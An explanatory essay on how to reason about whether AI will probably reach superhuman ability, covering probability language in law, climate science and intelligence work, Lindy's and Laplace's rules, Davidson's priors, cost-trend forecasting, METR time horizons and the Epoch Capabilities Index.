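# Whether AI will more likely than not reach superhuman ability, and how to argue about it under uncertainty

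## What the claim says and what "more likely than not" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do mental work, such as playing chess, translating, writing software or proving theorems. Since about 2019, companies have made these systems much more capable, largely by training them with more computing power and data. Some people think AI will keep improving until it exceeds humans at almost all intellectual work, while others think progress will level off first. In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe how human-level AI went within a decade from far-fetched speculation to something that many of the largest AI organisations aim to build in the next ten years. They think progress is unlikely to stop right at the human level, but allow that present methods may reach their limits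 by the end of the decade.

In a typical exchange, one person shows a graph of rising AI performance and says that AI will probably become superhuman. Another replies that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that grow almost exponentially at first and then level off. The blogger Scott Alexander argues against this reply in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He grants that the slogan is true, since no process can grow forever, and that some causes of AI progress are poorly understood, including why adding computing power works at all. But the slogan can't be used to predict when growth will level off. Both people can therefore admit that they may be wrong, but this rules out only probabilities of 0 and 100%. Someone can admit it whether they think superhuman AI is 5%, 55% or 95% likely.

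### Four things to fix first

The claim "AI will probably become superhuman" has no definite probability until the speaker specifies the level of ability, the date, the route, and whether the claim assumes that people won't deliberately halt the work.

Whether the claim is true depends mostly on whether "superhuman" refers to one domain or to general ability. If it means doing one kind of work better than the best human experts, the claim is already true, since AI passed the best human players of the board game Go years ago. Genewein and colleagues exclude such cases from what they call superintelligence, naming the Go program AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The current dispute is about general ability. As a starting point, *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by the research group AI Impacts, defines superhuman AI as a set of AI systems that together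 reach human-level performance across virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some.

This definition counts the systems together, so a large collection of specialised programs could qualify without any single all-round machine. Because no one person can do every job, AI Impacts compares the machines with the whole population, with each task going to a person who is good at it, at the price of that person's labour. In this dispute, generally superhuman AI means AI that at least equals people at virtually all intellectual tasks and far exceeds them at many. AI Impacts' definition is not limited to intellectual tasks, and it requires a wide margin on some tasks rather than many.

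Other writers use different thresholds. The AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Superintelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Genewein and colleagues require more of artificial superintelligence (ASI). It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only 2010 technology. Without that limit, they could match any AI by building and using it, which would make the comparison meaningless.

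Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at the lower end. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) uses it for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A machine might do most office work as well as a competent employee and still do worse than a good research department, so evidence that AGI is near is not yet evidence that ASI is near. Two people who both say "superhuman" may mean machines this different.

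The date matters almost as much. AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is very likely "at some point". Human brains show that a physical object can think at the human level. Nothing known suggests that brains are near the limit of what is possible, and machines are free of some constraints on brains, such as the size of the skull. A machine that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, so somebody would have reason to build it. This argument applies to the year 2400 as well as to 2040, so a reader could accept every step and still think that superhuman AI won't arrive this century.

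The same forecaster can give different answers for different dates. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On these figures, AGI is more likely than not by 2040 but not by 2030. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes the same distinction in a subtitle, "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". Bearish is investors' slang for expecting a fall, and bullish for expecting a rise. Patel's two views are consistent because they concern different dates.

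People also disagree, without noticing it, about how AI would reach superhuman ability. "Scaling" can mean improving AI with more computing power and data or, more broadly, continued improvement from any source. Genewein and colleagues list four ways AI might pass from the human level to ASI: more scaling, a change to a new kind of AI, large collectives of AI systems working together, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Several of these could happen at once. An argument that data or money for scaling will run out therefore counts directly against the claim that scaling in the narrow sense will produce superhuman AI, but it counts against the broader claim only if no other source of improvement takes over.

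The history of the airspeed record, which Astral Codex Ten cites, illustrates the difference. Three or four generations of engine raised the record, each improving until it reached its limits and a better kind replaced it. An engineer in the age of propellers who predicted that propeller aircraft would level off was right, but the airspeed record kept rising with newer engines. It eventually stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, with the ramjet, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

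AI Impacts calls the step from economic value to actual incentives relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences could cancel the reward for building superhuman AI. "AI will become superhuman unless people stop it" is therefore a different claim from "AI will become superhuman", and their probabilities can fall on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose someone gives generally superhuman AI by 2050 a 65% chance if nobody halts the work and a 5% chance if governments do, and thinks a halt is 30% likely. The overall probability is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 5%, or 47%, so this person thinks superhuman AI by 2050 is more likely than not if nobody halts the work, but less likely than not overall. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks climate scientists to assess and report the certainty of a conditional finding separately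 from that of the finding it depends on.

The one sentence covers twenty-four different claims, since it allows two levels of ability (in a domain or general), three dates (2030, 2050, ever), two routes and two conditions. Moving the date later, requiring less ability or admitting more routes can never make a claim less probable. Anyone who gives 60% to generally superhuman AI by 2040 through scaling alone must therefore give at least 60% to generally superhuman AI by 2050 from any source, and an opponent can fairly object if they don't.

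### How a one-off event can have a probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It does not require repeated trials, so a person can have a credence about whether AI will overtake people even though history happens only once. Some people are reluctant to use probabilities here because, on one common view, a probability is a long-run frequency, so a coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of a long run of tosses come up heads. A credence instead measures how strongly a person expects something, and we can find it by offering them a choice between bets. Suppose they can win the same prize, paid on the same day, either if generally superhuman AI exists by 2050 or if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 100 is red. Most people would rather bet on AI if the urn has 5 red balls, and on the urn if it has 95. At some number in between, the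 person no longer minds which bet to take. That number, as a percentage, is their credence that generally superhuman AI will exist by 2050.

Government analysts have had to put odds on single events for decades. Sherman Kent, who served on the board that wrote the American intelligence community's main forecasts, starts *Words of Estimative Probability* with a briefing about a foreign airfield. The length of its longest runway, 10,000 feet, is close to plain fact because a camera has recorded it. The claim that the airfield is military is a judgement about something already true or false, based on good but circumstantial evidence. Perhaps nobody alive can know whether the foreign government will lengthen the runway, since it may not have decided, but Kent still lets the analyst write "probably" about that.

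Whether AI will reach superhuman ability depends partly on facts that are already settled but still unknown, such as how far present methods can go. It also depends on what companies and governments will choose to build, fund or forbid. A single credence can take both kinds of uncertainty into account. Mastrandrea and colleagues, writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), likewise allow a probability for a single event, and accept expert judgement as a basis for it alongside statistics and models.

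A credence of 50% is different from having no idea. The IPCC does not allow its reports to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge; when evidence is thin and experts disagree, writers must say that instead. For such cases, Kent reserved the word "possible", with no adjective before it, to mean that the event is neither certain nor ruled out and that the analyst cannot give odds. Another honest way to express thin evidence is an imprecise probability, a range such as 30% to 70% instead of a single number. Someone whose range straddles 50% has accepted neither that superhuman AI is more likely than not nor the opposite.

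Credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 100%, so someone who says that AI will probably not be superhuman by 2035 has a credence above 50% in the denial. That credence needs justification just as a believer's does. The denial is true if progress levels off, but also if progress never slows and generally superhuman AI arrives in 2036. Good evidence for the denial may therefore not be evidence that progress will level off.

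### The 50% line in court, in climate science and in intelligence work

"More likely than not" means with a probability above 50%. The phrase is best known from civil law, where English judges decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities. Lord Hoffmann (2008), in *In re B (Children)*, compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. Once a court finds that something probably happened, it treats that as certain, and it cannot find only that something might have happened. This rule can conflict with the way people think. In the case behind the UK Supreme Court's *S-B (Children)* (2009), a trial judge who knew that one of two parents had injured a baby put the chances at 60% for the father and 40% for the mother, but did not decide between them. The Supreme Court ordered a complete rehearing and called such percentages positively unhelpful when a judge cannot identify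 who did it.

This rule settles questions about the past, and English judges do not use it for predictions. The Children Act 1989 lets a court step in when a child "is likely to suffer" significant harm. Hale (2013), in *In the matter of J (Children)*, explains that "likely" there means a real possibility that a court cannot sensibly ignore given how grave the harm would be, rather than more likely than not. The facts on which the court bases its prediction must still pass the 50% test. McGregor (2009), in *McGregor on Damages*, quotes a similar principle from an earlier judgment: a court treats a past fact that is more probable than not as certain, but when compensation depends on the future, it estimates the chances, whether above or below 50%, and adjusts the sum to match. The claim that AI will reach superhuman ability is a prediction. The legal standard gives "more likely than not" a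 clear meaning, but it does not make 50% the point at which a prediction starts to matter, and many decisions about AI do not depend on whether the probability is above 50%.

Climate scientists use "more likely than not" as one step on a scale of probability. In the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, while "about as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%. "More likely than not" is an extra term that authors may use where it fits. It means above 50%, the weakest claim on the scale that favors one side. In *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC's 2021 summary of the physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues make the stronger claim that greenhouse gases were very likely the main driver of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979. The IPCC also rates confidence separately from probability, by the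 quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This distinction matters for AI because new evidence should affect a 55% estimate based on a well-tested model very differently from one based on a hunch.

The panel attached numbers to its words to avoid a problem that Kent had met long before. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the questioner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ran from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so some of them thought an attack was unlikely. This was one phrase in one small group, but *The Definition of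 Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, also found much disagreement about expressions of this kind, though there was general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant.

Kent's remedy was a table with five steps, in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take about 10. By that table, someone who is 55% confident that AI will become superhuman should not say that it probably will, even though they consider it more likely than not.

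| Credence | English civil court, on a past fact | Mastrandrea and colleagues | Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | not proved | about as likely as not | probably not |
| 55% | proved | more likely than not, also about as likely as not | chances about even |
| 70% | proved | likely | probable |
| 95% | proved | extremely likely | almost certain |

A 50% cutoff also distorts disagreements. People who put the probability at 49% and 51% give opposite verdicts, though hardly any evidence could distinguish their views, while someone at 95% gives the same verdict as the person at 51% despite disagreeing a great deal. Asking for each person's probability and the date it applies to avoids both confusions.

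### One yearly chance, opposite verdicts

The effect of the date shows most clearly in a simple model. Suppose two people agree that, in any year in which generally superhuman AI does not yet exist, there is a 5% chance that it will arrive. The chance that it stays away for a whole year is then 0.95, and for *n* years in a row 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that it has arrived within *n* years is therefore

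P(*n*) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This comes to about 19% after 4 years, 50% after about 13.5 years and about 71% after 24 years. Counting from the end of 2026, those periods end in 2030, mid-2040 and 2050. If one of the two has 2030 in mind and the other 2050, the first will say that superhuman AI is unlikely and the second that it is more likely than not. Arguing about the evidence would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on all of it.

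The 5% figure is only an illustration, but it is close to what some people believe. Alexander's dates for AGI, a lower bar than superhuman ability, imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of a given year between 2027 and 2045, it has about a 6% chance of arriving that year.

Changing one assumption turns this into a real disagreement. Suppose the chance again starts at 5% but shrinks by a tenth every year, to 4.5%, then 4.05% and so on, as it might if the easy improvements came first and progress then dwindled. After 4 years the probability is 16%, so close to the 19% from a constant chance that the two views are nearly impossible to tell apart. After 24 years it is 37%, against 71% with a constant chance. Over unlimited time, the probability approaches 100% if the chance stays constant but never exceeds about 40% if it shrinks this way. A believer who expects a constant yearly chance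 and a doubter who expects a shrinking one would therefore give almost the same answer about 2030 but opposite answers about 2050.

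## What to expect of a trend when its causes are not understood

Suppose someone sees a graph of AI performance rising for seven years and knows nothing about what drives the rise. They can't tell whether the yearly chance that it will end is 2% or 40%, or whether that chance is growing. They can still form a prior (the probability they give a claim before considering the specific evidence for it) from how long the rise has lasted and what has happened to other trends.

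### Lindy's rule

Lindy's rule is that a process of unknown cause has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. For example, a book that has been in print for forty years has a 50% chance of staying in print for another forty. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the idea in 1982 after an anecdote about the regulars of Lindy's Deli, who predicted how long comedians' careers would last (Ord, *The Lindy Effect*, 2023).

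The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a general formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). It assumes that we come across the process at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so there is a 50% chance that this share is below a half and a 10% chance that it is below a tenth. Let *T* be the age of the process and *t* some further period. The process lasts at least *t* longer if its whole life is at least *T* + *t*, which means that the share already past is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is

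P(lasts at least *t* longer) = *T*/(*T* + *t*).

When *t* equals *T*, this comes to one half, which is Lindy's rule.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates the idea with a geyser. A walker who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted 10 minutes ago, and reasonably thinks it may well erupt within the hour. If the last eruption had been 100,000 years ago, the walker would not expect to see one. Alexander then applies the rule to AI, treating it as a complete mystery. He dates the current trend from 2019, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, so it was seven years old in May 2026. Its chance of lasting two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. He counts any change in the trend's shape as an end, so the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up.

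Alexander also writes that we might expect the trend to continue "on average" for another seven years. Seven years is the median, so the trend is as likely as not to last longer, but the mean is infinite. Gott's formula leaves a 9% chance that the trend lasts 70 more years and a 1% chance that it lasts 700 more. These long futures are improbable, but they add so many years to the average that it grows by about 16 years each time we look ten times further ahead, without limit.

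The distinction matters because another version of the rule does make the mean remaining life equal to the age, and Ord shows that the two versions are incompatible. In the second version, the chance of lasting *t* longer is the square of Gott's figure. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of ending within about 2.9 years.

### How far the rule can carry a trend

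Under Lindy's rule, a trend that has lasted for time *T* has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting for a further time *t*. The present AI trend is therefore more likely than not to reach a given level only if the time it still needs is shorter than the time it has already lasted. If the trend began seven years ago and needs five more years to produce generally superhuman AI, it has a 58% chance of lasting long enough. If it needs ten, the chance is 41%.

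Since *T* + *t* is the whole time from the start of the trend to the level in question, the probability equals the fraction of that time that has already passed. A trend that is seven years old and needs eight more has a 47% chance of reaching that level. If it is still on course two years later, it will be nine years old and need six more, and its chance will be 60%.

Nobody knows how many more years are needed, so it is better to average the formula's results over the possibilities. Someone who thinks that three years and twenty years are equally likely should average the results for each, 70% and 26%, which gives 48%. Putting the average wait of 11.5 years into the formula gives 38%, which is too low.

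What to expect of the trend depends heavily on when it began. One could date it from 2012, when a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Another possible start is late 2024, when companies began to offer models that reason at length before they answer.

| Start of the trend | Age | Lasts 2 more years | Lasts 4 more (to 2030) | Lasts 14 more (to 2040) |
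|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 88% | 78% | 50% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 64% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 33% | 13% |

So two people who both accept Lindy's rule can disagree about whether the trend will probably last until 2030. Each start date fits some meaning of "the trend", but whoever picks one must use the same standard for the end. If a new way of training models in 2024 counts as the start of a new trend, the next such change counts as its end. The 50% chance of an end within two years is then mostly a chance that methods will change again, which did not stop progress in 2024.

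### Laplace's rule

We can reach the same formula without assuming that we observe the process at a random moment. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely it is that a long run of identical results will end at the next trial. He imagined an urn containing an unknown share of black balls, with every share equally likely at first. After *n* white balls in a row, each put back after its draw, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. If we treat each year of AI progress as a white ball and the end of the trend as a black one, a seven-year-old trend has a one in nine chance of ending in the next year and an 80% chance of lasting at least two more years.

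The answer differs slightly from Gott's 78% because a year is an arbitrary unit. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will also have none. If it counts as ten one-year trials, the chance is 52%. As the trials get shorter, this probability approaches *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is Gott's formula.

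Laplace's approach also explains why a trend's age helps predict how long it will last. If we knew that trends had a 5% chance of ending each year, an old trend would be as likely to end next year as a young one. If the yearly chance is constant but unknown, however, every year a trend survives is evidence that its chance of ending is low. By Gott's formula, the chance of an end within the next year is 12.5% for a trend aged seven and 6.7% for one aged fourteen. Ord stresses that this difference reflects what the observer has learned, and that the trend itself need not have become any sturdier.

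Ord also considers cases where the underlying danger grows with age. If it grows in proportion to age, the squared formula applies, and a seven-year-old trend has a 60% chance of lasting two more years instead of 78%. If the danger grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age, the Lindy effect disappears. That could apply to AI if each further step costs several times as much as the last and the chance of running out of money rises just as steeply.

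### Counting failures instead of progress

Lindy's rule starts from the fact that AI is improving, whereas *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the fact that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a lower bar than generally superhuman AI. The field of AI began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. If each of those years counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

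Davidson rejects this figure because Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. He instead chooses a lower starting probability using reference classes, which are sets of past cases to compare with a new one. In a list of eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build and eventually built, the median time taken was 75 years. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a yearly chance below 1 in 130.

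Davidson uses these and similar comparisons, all of which he calls fairly weak, to settle on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. If the first-year chance is 1/*N*, the chance for the next year after *n* years without success is 1/(*N* + *n*). After 64 such years it is 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing fast, so a calendar year may be a poor measure of effort. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research work instead of a year, the 4% rises to 8%. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used, it rises to 15%. Davidson combines these approaches, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

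The start date matters much less here than in Gott's formula. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the result only from 4% to 5%, since someone who already expected a long wait learns little from a few more decades of failure. The choice of reference class matters a great deal. With a first-year chance of 1 in 50 the result is 12%, and with 1 in 3,000 it is 0.5%.

These results look much more pessimistic than Lindy's rule, which gives a seven-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting the ten years to 2036. Neither calculation uses any knowledge of how AI works. But the 41% assumes that ten more years of the trend would be enough to reach the goal, while Davidson deliberately leaves out how close AI is to the goal and how fast it is approaching. He acknowledges that some people consider these the most important evidence. His 8% is therefore a prior from 2021 for others to update, and anyone who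 quotes it as a current forecast ignores all the progress since.

### How well other technological trends have held up

Someone who doesn't understand AI can still learn how often extrapolation has worked for other technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting laws on cost records for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with each record covering 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available up to a past date and checking it against what happened next.

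Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised form of Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two laws give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for nearly all the technologies studied. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors were nearly always in the same direction and similar in size, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

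Nagy and colleagues found that costs could be forecast, but less accurately further into the future. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 28 times the bottom for 2030.

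Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain this widening with a simple model. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the steady amount from the last *m* years and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/*m*.

Forecasts that extend a trend become less accurate further ahead because random shocks accumulate and any slight error in the estimated rate of progress adds up year after year. With five years of data, the typical error is about three times as large twenty years ahead as it is five years ahead. Errors followed this pattern well in more than 6,000 hindcasts, which used earlier data to forecast the past progress of 53 technologies up to twenty years ahead. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at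 the longest horizons, but there was no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

This record supports extrapolating further than Lindy's rule does. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. A technology is therefore more likely than not to have passed a given level by any date after the central forecast crosses it, even if that takes longer than the trend has existed. For a seven-year-old trend that needs ten more years to reach the level, the model gives a probability of about 50% at ten years and more after that, while Lindy's rule gives at most 41%.

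There are two reasons to be careful about applying Farmer and Lafond's findings on cost trends to AI. First, they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled could be dropped for the same reason, so the remaining sample may make extrapolation look safer than it is. Second, the data mostly record unit costs. A cheaper solar panel does the same job as an expensive one, whereas generally superhuman AI would have to do jobs that no AI can do now.

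### When a trend's age is a poor guide

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that Gott's argument fails as soon as we learn how old the process is. A random moment is as likely to fall in the first half of a life as in the second, but once we know the age, our prediction should depend on how long such things usually last. Caves's paper *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) describes how in 1999 he listed the 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's formula, each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and none of the six dogs lived to twice its age.

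Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the formula applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He also reports successful tests of the formula, which gives a 95% chance that a process will continue for between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Of 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, nearly 95% stayed in office for a further period within those limits. But Caves points out in an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, that the limits for the journal *Nature* were about 3 and 4,800 years, a range so wide that anyone could have been right. Such a success hardly supports the formula's 50% figure, which is the one that matters for AI.

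Caves concludes that the formula is reasonable only when we can't identify any time scale for the process. Gott also uses it when there may be a time scale but he doesn't know what it is. AI doesn't fit Caves's condition well, because we know something about how fast companies can build data centres and how long they can keep multiplying their spending. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offers Lindy's rule as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. The rule is weak even as a default, and good evidence about the causes of progress should easily outweigh it.

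We may also not be observing AI at a random moment. Gott would not use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Similarly, people are arguing about AI now because it has recently improved so much. A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially until it arrives, half of them will be asking within the last doubling before its arrival. This would make AI likely to arrive sooner than Gott's formula implies. But by the same reasoning, if interest grows until progress stops, a typical observer is living close to when it stops.

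The freedom to choose a reference class is a more serious problem. A doubter can compare AI with grand research goals, and a believer can compare it with technologies whose costs kept falling. Suppose someone thinks the present trend must last ten more years to produce superhuman AI. Lindy's rule gives it a 58% chance of lasting that long if it began in 2012, 41% if it began in 2019 and 17% if it began in 2024. The cost studies suggest about 50%, and Davidson gave 8% for AGI by 2036. Because none of these comparisons is absurd, a person with no other evidence should hold an imprecise probability that straddles 50%, and should distrust anyone who presents only the comparison that suits them.

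Even a trend that never ends may fall short of superhuman ability. If each year's gain is half the size of the previous year's, progress continues forever, but the total never exceeds twice the first year's gain. We can use Lindy's rule to estimate how likely such a pattern is to persist, but not whether it leads to superhuman ability. Progress could also continue by other means after the present trend ends, as with the airspeed record.

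## What the measurements of AI progress show and where they disagree

Lindy's rule uses only the age of a trend, but to estimate how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go, we need a measure of what it can do. Researchers mostly use three: the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can manage; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score; and pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. Whether AI progress sped up in early 2026 depends on the measure. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster than before, while the ECI kept to its earlier trend.

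### Time horizon: difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It measures how hard a task is by paying skilled people to do it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge of it, like a new employee. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

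An AI model then attempts each task six times. Models succeed less often at longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its probability of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 5 hours and β is 1, it should succeed at 91% of half-hour tasks and 9% of 50-hour tasks.

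The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model spends working, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

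METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the change since 2023 came from the new tasks, not the models. On the new collection, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%, which makes the trend between them steeper. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in an update of 20 November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the original figure.

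The horizons of the strongest models are also the least certain. The first four rows below come from METR's January figures, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 3 |
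| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The last range is so wide because METR has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those; the other 26 times are estimates. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has to extrapolate to find the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%, and small changes in the results change that estimate a lot. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

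Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for such errors. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings are systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling every horizon would not change the ratio between a new model's horizon and an old one's.

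An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, if the best human experts did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for an ordinary expert, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

Time horizons also leave out most kinds of work. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would differ by several orders of magnitude, and the models it tests do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam estimates from ECI scores that the best models of 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon (the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five) of 26.7 hours on METR's kind of task. The company data imply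 about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Comparing the same models in both settings narrows the gap to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

These comparisons are good evidence that a METR horizon isn't the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but weaker evidence about the models' ability. If a fifth of the tasks people give to AI are impossible or too vague to complete, no model can get above 80% at any length, however capable it is. Naam takes up this objection, but the size of the gap still depends on how common such tasks are.

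### The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests on one scale

A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, is useful only for a while. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, so it can't distinguish between two very weak models or two very strong ones. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, using a method that psychologists developed for human tests. It assumes that each model has an ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness α, so that

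score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When α is 1, a model scores 88% if its ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below. Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores at once.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and model B scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, B is two units more able than A, and the hard benchmark is two units harder than the easy one. If model C scores 88% on the hard benchmark and never takes the easy one, it is two units above B and four above A, even if no single test separates A from C well. Epoch AI can link models released years apart in this way because many models take overlapping sets of benchmarks.

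METR uses the same curve, with *C* as the logarithm of a model's time horizon and *D* as the logarithm of the human working time. METR gets the difficulty of a task from human timings, while Epoch AI infers it from how models score. The ECI can therefore cover many more subjects, but its units have no meaning outside the scale, so a model that scores 165 is not 10% more capable than one that scores 150. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

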